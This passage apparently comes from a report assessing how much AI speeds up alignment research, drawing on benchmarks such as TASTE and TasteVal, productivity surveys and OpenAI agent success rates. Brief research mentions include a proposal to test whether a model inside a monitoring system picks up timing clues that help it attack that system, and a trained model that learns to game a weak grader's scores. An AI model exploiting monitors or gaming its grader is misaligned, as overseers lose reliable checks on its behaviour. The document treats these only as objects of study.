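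The team cannot tell whether the model lies less or the probe does not work on this model or with this prompt. To find out, it has to collect answers it knows are true or false, test the probe on them, and possibly build a new probe and repeat the measurement. If the team had seen the qualifier, it would probably have tested the probe first, which might take half a day. If it does not notice the problem, it may publish a false safety result, and others may build on it.

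If each summary saves 40 minutes of reading and the mistake wastes 80 hours of work, one such mistake cancels the time saved by 120 summaries. The risk is much smaller when a researcher uses summaries only to decide which papers to read, because they will see the qualifier when they read the paper.

### Tools built for the alignment literature

General literature tools cover alignment unevenly. OpenScholar searches only academic papers and academic websites, so it misses the conceptual work on the Alignment Forum. Weighting papers by citation count also favours established work, which is a disadvantage in a young field where important results may be a few months old.

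The 2022 dataset by Kirchner and colleagues addressed the first problem by combining preprints with forum posts. General assistants can now search the web and read forum posts, so such a collection is probably less important as a source of text. It could still be useful for testing whether an assistant finds the right posts.

AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, has a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation on alignment texts. Its sources include the site's own articles, preprints, and posts from the Alignment Forum and related forums that have received enough votes. In 2024 it ran on GPT-3.5, and its developers expected it at first to give users access to existing knowledge more than to serve as a research partner. It is unclear how many alignment researchers use it or how often its answers are right. A small version of the OpenScholar test could measure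 its accuracy if alignment researchers wrote the questions and checked every citation in the answers.

### Time saved, with and without checking

Elicit claims to shorten a systematic review by up to 80%, or 16 hours. Lau and Golder quote this claim but did not test it. If both figures describe the same review, it would take 20 hours by hand and 4 with Elicit, a fivefold speed-up. Those 20 hours can only be part of the work, since Lau and Golder say a systematic review usually takes 6 to 18 months. Bianchi and colleagues did not measure time either, and conclude that people still need to check what Elicit extracts.

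Asai and colleagues' experts needed 56 minutes on average to research and write an answer without a language model. Nobody timed how long a person takes to get an equally trustworthy answer with OpenScholar, but checking the answer would probably take most of that time. If an answer contains ten claims and comparing each with its source takes three minutes, checking them all takes half an hour, and the work speeds up by a factor of at most 1.9. A researcher who needs to rely on only two of the claims could finish in six minutes, a speed-up by a factor of about 9. These checking times are invented, and the comparison leaves out that experts who write their own answers also get to know the papers.

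Language models therefore probably save alignment researchers a lot of time when they explore an unfamiliar topic or decide which papers to read. They probably save little when researchers need to be sure that nobody has tried an idea, or when an experiment depends on the exact conditions of an earlier result.

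## Experiments on generating and judging research ideas

Brainstorming requires both producing ideas and choosing among them. A language model can list fifty possible experiments in a minute, but a researcher may need weeks to carry out each one, so the list is useful only if someone can tell which experiments are worth doing. Researchers call this ability research taste, which *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. Several of the tests below use alignment proposals or papers, which makes them closer to alignment research than the trials of coding and literature tools. However, all of the tests measure the quality of ideas or choices, and none measures how much time a researcher saves.

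### Ratings before and after the work is done

The best-known comparison of human and model research ideas comes from natural language processing. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than a hundred researchers in the field. Some of them wrote ideas for new projects, and a language model generated ideas on the same topics. Reviewers who did not know where each idea came from rated the model's ideas as more novel (5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale) but slightly less feasible.

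A year later, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, by the same three researchers, tested whether the ratings would change once the ideas were carried out. Each of 43 researchers was given a randomly chosen idea, written by either a human or a model. They each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

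The model dates from 2024, so the ratings are weak evidence about current models. The drop still matters for anyone who evaluates ideas today. A proposal can sound original because it skips the practical difficulty that put other people off. Someone who works on it for 100 hours will notice the omission, but a reviewer who reads it for a few minutes may not.

### How TASTE tests judgement

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, a benchmark published in August, tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. A model sees two proposals and has to say which one experienced researchers prefer. The team built the test in four steps:

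1. It collected 93 human-written proposals from Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each proposal to questions that might have prompted it. The team discarded poor questions, added some of its own and ended up with 45. Opus 4.6, working through a longer series of prompts with paper summaries to draw on, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to them.
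2. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals and stated whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong.
3. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The team kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. It also allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs made up of 50 different proposals.

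One question, for example, was what research could help anticipate attacks that a safeguard's testers had not thought of. Opus 4.6 proposed measuring whether a model running inside a monitoring system picks up clues, such as delays in responses, that help it attack the system.

Most of the increase in agreement came from the filtering in the last step. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53% of the time before the discussions, which is about chance. Discussion alone did not improve this, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It reached 68% only among the 65 of 353 comparisons judged with strong confidence after discussion. Requiring a gap of two points raised it further, to 83%, on the few pairs of proposals that answered the same question.

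The team also used transcripts of the discussions to classify why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models at their highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

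| Who judged the pairs | Agreement with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, highest effort | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5, lowest effort | 48% |
| Lowest-scoring model | about 41% |

Every model except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing could produce. General ability did not help much, since even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models on other tests, scored near chance.

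Baig and colleagues identified two causes. Models were sensitive to the order of the proposals, and swapping it changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they and the human judges had been told not to focus on this. Examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped only some models. Models given these examples often used simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

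Splitting the pairs by whether both proposals answered the same question shows the second problem clearly. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. That is a difference of only three pairs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but it is consistent with the models' written justifications. These referred mainly to the question in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same one, and in 5% of cases otherwise.

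### How much the gap means

With 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the best of 19 models could reach 60% partly by luck. But Fable 5 also improved with effort when it scored one proposal at a time, rising from 46% to 58%, which makes pure luck less likely. The researchers' 77% is uncertain too, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals and the team had to compare scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

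The comparison also favours the humans, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague while the models judged alone, and the team kept only the cases in which a researcher felt sure. On an ordinary pair, before any discussion, a second researcher would have predicted the first one's preference little better than chance. TASTE therefore shows that models trail researchers on fairly clear cases that the researchers have discussed, but not that a typical researcher has reliable taste that models lack. The researchers also judged quickly, spending about six minutes on each proposal alone and another four discussing it, according to the published timetable.

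All the proposals came from Opus 4.6, so the benchmark does not test whether models would recognise an excellent human proposal. This matters less for brainstorming with a model, where the researcher also has to choose among model-written ideas. The design also gives some evidence that the ideas are worth reading. The two scores in a pair differ by at least two points, so the better proposal must have received at least a 3, on a scale where 1 stood for typical language model output and 5 for the work of a full-time safety researcher.

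The most serious objection to TASTE is that it treats the researchers' judgements as the correct answers, although nobody carried out the proposals. The 43 projects in the follow-up by Si and his colleagues showed that opinions of an idea can change considerably once someone carries it out. The ten researchers came from two organisations and may also favour the same fashionable ideas, so a model that disagrees with them could be right. But agreement is the correct measure for one use that many respondents to the 2022 survey wanted, which was getting comments on their drafts from an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers. A model that cannot predict which of two proposals such researchers prefer is not yet a good substitute for them.

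In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported worse results for the models on TASTE. He says that once a shortcut is removed from the benchmark, scores decline over time, most steeply for OpenAI's models, and eventually fall below chance. If that is correct, newer models do have consistent preferences about research, and these are the opposite of the researchers'. He suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy. But the claim is unconfirmed, and he gives it only two sentences, with no figures and no description of the shortcut. With so few pairs, a score somewhat below 50% could also be noise.

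### Predicting a paper's missing experiments

Another possible test is to show a model only the main finding of a published paper, ask which further experiments are needed, and count how many of its proposals match what the researchers did. This tests a narrower kind of taste, the ability to see which controls and extensions a finding needs to convince others.

In July 2026, seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to propose the hidden experiments from four recent alignment papers. Each model could make up to 64 proposals per paper, and Opus 4.8 judged whether a proposal matched a hidden experiment. Together, the models found all 8 hidden experiments from one paper, 11 of 12 from another and 7 of 9 from a third, but only 2 of 7 from the fourth. The results depended more on the paper than on the model. GPT-5.5 did best, finding about 21 of the 36 experiments on average, while Fable 5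 found about 16.

The fourth paper showed that mixing harmful and similar harmless training data can produce a model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles the harmful part. The models proposed the obvious next steps, such as changing the proportions of the mixture. The other five hidden experiments connected the finding to inoculation prompting, a training technique in which the instructions ask for the bad behaviour so that the model does not learn to show it unasked. No model made that connection. Some of their unmatched proposals were still sensible, such as checking whether a tester who knew nothing about the training data could discover what triggers the misbehaviour. The test therefore measures how predictable a paper is more than how good a model's ideas are.

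A model that had seen a paper in training could have recalled its experiments instead of working them out, so each model first had to say whether it recognised the paper. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 claimed to recognise one paper, and the totals exclude their results for it. They were probably wrong, because the paper appeared after their training data ended and no model could name any of its authors in a later check. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the results, but it also shows that asking models whether they recognise a paper is an unreliable test for memorisation.

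Others have used citations as the standard. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 ranked 38 papers on training language models with rewards, based on descriptions of the papers' central ideas. All three were about equally bad at predicting which papers had gathered citations fastest. This is weak evidence about alignment research, because the papers were about making models more capable and citations depend on fashion and the authors' fame as well as quality.

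### Training a model to plan experiments

Poor judgement might also come from training, since developers have mostly trained models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to plan alignment experiments. They used about 300 real project proposals for training and 60 for testing, taken from the Anthropic fellowship and MATS, another research fellowship. For each proposal, Haiku had to plan the best first experiment in about 1,000 words, with enough detail for someone to carry it out.

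Ye and Benton wanted to find out how few expert judgements such training needs. They had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade the plans in place of a human expert so that they could collect as many judgements as they liked. Training Haiku directly on Opus's grades raised its average by 18 points, which they took as the target. They then let a copy of Haiku do most of the grading and measured the gap closed, the share of those 18 points that each method recovered.

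| Who graded the plans during training | Gap closed | Judgements needed from Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% (by definition) | on the order of 100,000 |
| Haiku 4.5 with the grading instructions written for Opus | 39% | only to decide when to stop |
| Haiku 4.5 with a scoring guide written by Opus | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5 retrained on Opus's written feedback | 100% | 10 times fewer |

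With the grader that had no extra training, the plans at first earned higher grades from both that grader and Opus. After a few hundred training steps, the model was learning to add features that raised only the weak grader's grades, and Opus's grades began to fall.

The experiment shows that training a small model can lead a particular judge to rate its plans much more highly. It does not show whether the plans became better, because no person graded them and nobody ran the experiments. There is some reason to doubt that they did, since the judge, Opus 4.5, was one of the models that did no better than chance on TASTE. Opus may be better at grading a plan for a given project than at choosing between projects, but Ye and Benton did not set out to check this.

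Replacing Opus with people would be expensive. Even a tenth of the 100,000 judgements would take almost 1,700 hours of expert time, at ten minutes each as in TASTE. Experts would also have to agree with each other much more often than TASTE's researchers did at first, or the model would learn from noise.

### Choosing the next step

Models look considerably better in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It gave various models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best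 model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

These figures are high mainly because of how the moments were chosen. Anthropic says that it picked cases where the human's decision left room for improvement, and that the test is therefore not a like-for-like comparison. A footnote reports the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of them. This lower figure makes it unlikely that the judge simply favours other copies of Claude, which is what the check was meant to test, and it shows how much the result depends on the sample.

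Neither figure says how often a model would beat a researcher at an ordinary moment. As a rough guide, suppose that every moment is either a detour or a strong move, and call the share of detours p. The model's overall win rate would then be:

win rate = 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

If researchers took detours a fifth of the time, the model would win about 29% of comparisons. It would win half only if they took detours about 68% of the time. Real sessions also contain many moments in between, so these numbers only illustrate how far 64% is from a general win rate.

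Selection does not explain everything, though. In Anthropic's test, the goal was fixed and the model could read a detailed record of what had already gone wrong. The judge also knew how the session turned out, so its verdict rested partly on facts. In TASTE, the choice is which of two projects is more worthwhile, and no such facts exist. Models may really be better at the kind of decision in Anthropic's test. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months on the same moments suggests that they are also improving at it, although each figure is uncertain by roughly eight points at this sample size.

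Sherburn's *TasteVal*, published in October, gives stronger evidence for this. It consists of eight open-ended tasks that resemble research at AI companies. The model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent carries them out. Every model uses the same agent, so the comparison doesn't depend on their coding skill. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each task as the standard.

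Experimental taste is measured by how much computing power a researcher needs for experiments to reach a given score, so someone who reaches the expert's score with half the computing power has twice the taste. Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, meaning it needed about 43% of the computing power that the best expert used. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be small or very large. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The leading models have doubled their result on this measure about every three months since December 2025, but progress in their final scores has not sped up, and those take more than 14 months to double.

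TasteVal gives the model a research problem and a score to improve, so it doesn't test picking the problem, which is the first part of Sherburn's own definition. Its tasks also come from general AI research, not alignment. The result probably carries over to alignment projects that have a trustworthy score, where agents already devise new methods by themselves. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends giving models such projects because anyone can check the outcome. People would still have to decide which scores are worth raising and handle questions that are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

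### What brainstorming with current models is good for

A suggestion's usefulness depends largely on how quickly the researcher can reject it if it is bad. Researchers can quickly reject a bad objection, alternative explanation or proposed control. In the crew experiment, a researcher could ask for twenty rival explanations of the model's choices. Dismissing a silly one takes a minute, and a single good one, such as a difference in the length of the memos, could prevent weeks of work on a false result. The test with hidden experiments suggests that models find many of the checks a paper needs if they can make many proposals. They are less likely to find a connection to a distant part of the literature.

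Models are also worth asking when a project is stuck, as in the detours Anthropic studied, where a model's fresh suggestion was often better than what the researcher did. When a researcher already has a strong plan, the same evidence is a reason not to drop it just because a model prefers something else.

Choosing a project is different, because a researcher may take months to discover that a choice was bad. Models can suggest some decent projects, but a shortage of ideas may not be what holds researchers back. Anthropic says that its staff, working with highly capable models, now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Asking the model to rank its own list is risky, because the models in TASTE did worst on proposals that answer the same question. If a researcher wants a ranking anyway, it makes sense to leave out the original question and present the proposals in more than one order, but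 the evidence for this advice is thin.

All of this evidence comes from empirical research. TASTE contains no conceptual proposals, and a conceptual researcher cannot run a quick experiment to see whether a suggested definition or argument is good. Easily generated objections to a draft may still help conceptual researchers, for the same reason they may help empirical ones, but none of these tests measured that.

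Even very good brainstorming would save little time directly. One respondent to the 2022 survey spent 15% of their time developing ideas, so a model that did all of that instantly would speed up their work by a factor of only 1.18. The same respondent thought that ideas were probably the highest-impact part of the work, so better ideas could increase its value by much more. That gain depends on picking the right problem, which is the part of research taste where there is the least evidence that current models do well.

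## What researchers say about their own speed-up

The trials and skill tests each cover a narrow piece of research. Researchers also spend time on meetings, planning, reading and writing, and no experiment has measured how AI changes the value of their work as a whole. Most of the evidence on this comes from asking people. In 2026, technical workers typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The few alignment researchers who have described their own gains report anything from large time savings on code to almost no help with new theory.

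### METR's survey of technical workers

METR's survey, run from February to April 2026, is one of the most detailed. Its 349 respondents include 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found most of them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its staff's professional contacts. It paid about 70% of respondents an average of $200. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, but the response rate was far higher among its own staff and their contacts.

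METR asked about speed and value separately. The speed question was about how much AI changes the time that tasks take. For value, which METR defined as whatever respondents, their team or its leadership would find valuable, there were three questions:

- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
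- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median time speed-up was 3x. The median value gain was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed-up to exceed the value gain by even more.

The questions about months and fraction of value should give matching answers, since someone who would have needed two months to do the work should also say they would have produced half the value in one. The answers differed noticeably, which surprised METR. METR also expected people to name a larger number of copies than of months, because several people lose time coordinating with each other, but the answers showed no clear difference. Respondents may have relied more on a general impression than on calculation.

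METR asked one of the value questions about three dates, and the median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. Everyone gave all three answers in the same survey, so the apparent trend relies on memory for the first figure and a forecast for the last.

The 2025 figure also calls for caution because it nearly equals the speed-up that developers in METR's first trial expected (1.32) when AI was actually slowing them down. If people still overestimated by the same proportion, a reported speed-up of 2 would mean a real one of about 1.3. But the size of the error may have changed along with the tools. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant in that trial could accept that AI had slowed the work down a few months earlier but found a slowdown much harder to believe with newer models.

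METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses because they had many irregularities. Only about a third of respondents had none, and the most common problem was an impossible division of working time. As another check, METR asked what people would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This seems to fit a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence because Claude had estimated the salaries, some people offered more than their entire pay, and employers receive most of the value of an employee's work.

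METR checked the claims of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and could not confirm a gain of that size for any of them. It looked at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that did not match METR's sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspects that this raised the quantity more than the value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

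METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR suggests four possible reasons. Its employees know about the past gap between believed and measured speed-up, and may have corrected for it or overcorrected. They may also do different kinds of tasks, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, that its employees corrected for the gap.

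The difference in tasks would matter most for alignment. METR's staff study what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, which is probably closer to alignment research than most respondents' work is. If their work explains their answers, alignment researchers may also gain less than technical workers in general.

People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains. This could mean that practice and new code make AI more useful, or that people who find it useful use it more.

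### Polls at AI companies

In late 2024, a group of forecasters asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress, the invention of better methods for building models. Most estimated that AI made this progress about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Since then, most of the published figures from inside AI companies have come from Anthropic, which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025. It has also polled staff about particular models and reported the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

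| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 4 researchers at leading AI companies | Algorithmic progress at their company | About 1.1–1.2 |
| 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | Their own productivity | 1.5 |
| November 2025 | 18 Anthropic staff, mostly heavy users | Their own productivity with Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean 3.2 |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff from a wider range of roles | Their own productivity with Opus 4.6 | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
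| April 2026 | About 130 Anthropic staff | Their own productivity with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Geometric mean about 4 |

The reported gains rise over time, but the people and the questions also changed. The four researchers in 2024 estimated progress across a whole company, which also depends on computing power, so their answers should be lower than estimates of personal productivity. The forecasters suspected that at least two people had confused the two measures. They later listed all the answers they had received up to March 2025, including one from a former researcher, and the answers ranged from just over 1 to 2.

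The 132 people in the 2025 survey said their gain had grown from 20% to 50% in a year. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for this study, staff had to recall their AI use twelve months earlier, so their estimate of the growth probably relies on memory. They also had to give their names, which may have discouraged some from expressing doubts about their employer's main product.

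For the Opus 4.5 poll, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Each participant spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. The median reported speed-up stayed at 2, but the change in participants may have hidden an improvement.

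The means in such small polls depend heavily on one or two people. Answers about Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain. If only one person gave the highest answer, leaving it out would lower the mean from 152% to about 115%.

Researchers' answers also changed on follow-up. Anthropic uses these polls partly to judge whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 people asked about Opus 4.6 said it already could, or probably could after three months of work on the software around it. Some of the five had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, such as a very low estimate of their own gain. Anthropic contacted all of them, and each either had been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. In a similar survey about Mythos Preview, 5 of 18 gave comparable answers. Anthropic did not follow these up, but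 suspects the number would have fallen again.

The fourfold productivity gain is the geometric mean of answers to a separate poll about Mythos Preview. A few very large answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean, so it is unlikely that a handful of enthusiasts produced the whole figure. But it is unclear what the respondents meant by productivity.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one natural reading of the figure, that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings and planning as well as coding. The essay's author, who works at an AI safety non-profit, finds this very unlikely. He guesses, with low confidence, that the true figure is about 1.55, and believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. His guess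 relies partly on conversations with such employees, so it is another informed opinion rather than a measurement. The poll is easier to believe if staff meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, because extra tasks that take little effort with AI inflate that measure.

Anthropic's leadership gives lower figures for the company as a whole. In February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models sped up the company's work by perhaps 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Anthropic also concludes that the fourfold gain in the Mythos poll corresponds to less than a twofold speed-up in progress.

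### What alignment researchers report

None of these figures is specific to alignment, so the closest evidence comes from individual alignment researchers writing about their own work.

One of them works on parameter decomposition, a branch of interpretability that tries to split a trained network into simpler parts. He wrote in a forum post that he had underestimated how much AI could speed up safety research. About a year earlier, he had thought a tenfold speed-up would require AI capable enough to be very dangerous. He still believed that good ideas were the main bottleneck, but he had come to think that researchers waste a lot of effort testing them. His team would program a small variant of an algorithm, try many settings in runs of less than an hour, compare some fairly clear scores and start again. They had more than twenty possible training objectives and many other settings, so they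 could not test every combination at the outset.

He estimated that AI had sped up this work by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in the previous month or two. With 6 to 12 months of better tools around existing models, he thought the work could go 3 to 5 times as fast as it had a year earlier.

Two months later he added a correction. His team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs now took more than three hours and the results were harder to interpret. The researchers had to think more carefully about which variants to try. He expected better tools to speed up this work by a factor of only 1.5 to 2. He stood by the higher estimate for the earlier experiments, but thought he had been wrong to generalise from them.

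The speed-up from a coding agent can depend heavily on how long each experiment runs. Suppose, for illustration, that an experiment takes two hours to program and one hour to run, and an agent cuts the programming to 15 minutes. The whole cycle shrinks from 3 hours to 1.25, a speed-up of 2.4. With a six-hour run, it shrinks from 8 hours to 6.25, a speed-up of only 1.28. A researcher can do other work while a model trains, so the difference in total output may be smaller, but each result still takes longer to arrive when the run is longer.

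Another researcher replied that people do spend a ridiculous amount of time on such chores, but said these are not very easy to automate. He had already shortened his experiments by improving his set-up, and expected further gains more from better infrastructure than from handing work to agents. If he is right, some of the speed-up people attribute to AI may come from reorganising their work.

Conceptual researchers report a sharper divide between the tasks where models help and those where they don't. Agent foundations, for example, tries to give precise mathematical accounts of notions such as agency, abstraction and optimisation. In a 2026 forum discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher said that a colleague tries to hand something to a language model at least once a day on average. For theory, the researcher finds that models work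 best as an improved search engine for known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they can combine several such facts into a proof that is technically demanding but conceptually simple. For anything new, the researcher finds them almost always useless, because they string together relevant-sounding words without making sense.

The same researcher reported that Claude Code had recently begun to speed up the team's programming dramatically. It could write simple empirical tests that usually tested roughly what the team had asked for. But the researcher thought it had mediocre taste, so letting it work without close supervision would harm their research code.

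Participants also discussed whether two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had changed this. One participant saw no significant difference but admitted to having become lazy about testing. Another called them definite upgrades at things earlier models already did fairly well, and left open whether they could help with new theory. Nobody gave a figure for the overall speed-up, and this is one small team's experience, but it suggests that a conceptual researcher's gain depends largely on how much of the work is programming or looking up known results.

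Similarly, the forecasters who polled AI company researchers in 2024 predicted that people outside those companies would generally report larger speed-ups, because their work needs less computing power and sometimes involves newer code or requires less expertise. This describes much empirical alignment research with small models, but not alignment research on the largest models, where the speed-up may be closer to what AI companies see in their own research.

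### Why people misjudge their speed-up

To estimate a speed-up, people have to imagine how the same weeks would have gone without AI. Looking back, they may remember the typing a model saved them and forget the checking it caused. In one session that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview wrote a long technical tutorial with interactive figures. The user caught four factual errors, asked for fact-checking twice and still found mistakes afterwards.

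New models may make this worse. In a debate about the Mythos poll, one commenter observed that people who have just got a major new model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their days and now go quickly, and have not yet noticed which other tasks will hold them up next.

Anthropic similarly scaled back its early impressions of Mythos Preview. In the first weeks, there were several claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only the positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that people had underrated.

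When people estimate their speed-up, many also count the time they would have needed for tasks they would never have done without AI. One researcher with a background in physics said that AI often made her 2 to 10 times as productive, but that she would not take on many of her projects if she had to do everything by hand. When METR (2026) analysed how its staff used Claude Code, one person looked back at eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have happened without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

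Suppose someone with the same mix of tasks does in 10 hours what would have taken 40 hours without AI. The time speed-up is 4, but about 19 of the 40 hours are for tasks the person would have skipped without AI. If those tasks are worth nothing, the 10 hours produced what would otherwise have taken about 21, so the value gain is about 2.1, and it is higher if the tasks are worth something.

People make a similar error when they report the speed-up on tasks where they used AI as if it applied to the whole day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent that makes the work four times as fast, and four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall speed-up is 2.5 times.

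Finally, survey respondents are not typical. METR suspects its respondents may have thought more about AI than others or hold unusual views on it, and half of them regularly used Claude Code. By contrast, in Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025), a broader survey of technology workers, half of those who used language models did so for two hours a week or less. Most people had little access to good coding agents at the time, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

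METR's second trial had the opposite problem of missing many enthusiasts, so its time speed-ups of 1.04 and 1.22 are probably too low. The survey's median of 3 is probably too high. The survey also came several months later and did not limit people to tasks they were willing to do without AI. The true speed-up for such workers is probably between these figures, but that range runs from almost no gain to threefold.

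## Records of AI use in laboratories and firms

AI companies record how long their staff's agents run, what the agents cost, and how much code and how many experiments result. These records rely less on memory than surveys do and cover far more work than the trials. Most published records come from OpenAI and Anthropic and describe AI development in general, though a few of OpenAI's figures are specific to safety research.

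### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 18 November the company followed up with figures on how often agents finish researchers' tasks on their own. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) sorts the tasks by how long a person would need for them:

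| Estimated human time | Success rate, March 2026 | Success rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

How much time this saves depends on what it costs to try the agent first. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking its work, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. For a task that takes three hours by hand, with a success rate of p, the expected time in hours is:

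expected time = 0.5 + 3(1 − p)

At the March success rate, this comes to 2.81 hours, a time speed-up of only 1.07. At the October rate, it is 2.12 hours, a speed-up of about 1.4. The half hour is an invented figure, and the formula leaves out two effects. A failed attempt may contain work that the researcher can still use, which would make the speed-up larger, and a failure that nobody notices may lose the researcher much more than three hours, which would make it smaller.

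According to the September account, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months.

Success varies widely by kind of task. The news site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives some of the rates that OpenAI published:

| Task | Success rate |
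|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models for users) | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

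Empirical alignment work includes some tasks that agents handle well and some that they don't. In the crew experiment, for example, someone had to watch training runs, which agents at OpenAI do well, and build an invented world to train and test the model in, which they usually fail at. But OpenAI's systems are probably much larger than the code for a small alignment project, so agents may do better at the same kinds of task in a small project.

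OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could explain part of the rise since March. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks, and monitoring makes up 10% of their tasks and coding the rest, their overall success rate is about 30%. If monitoring grows to 40%, the rate rises to about 47% even though the agents have not improved. However, OpenAI also found in September that researchers were handing over higher-level and longer tasks more often than before. If these tasks were also harder, the agents improved more than the success rates show.

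How success was judged is another weak point. For the September account, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the excluded tasks failed more often than the rest, the reported success rates are too high. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. An automatic classifier would probably also miss the silent errors that do the most damage in alignment experiments.

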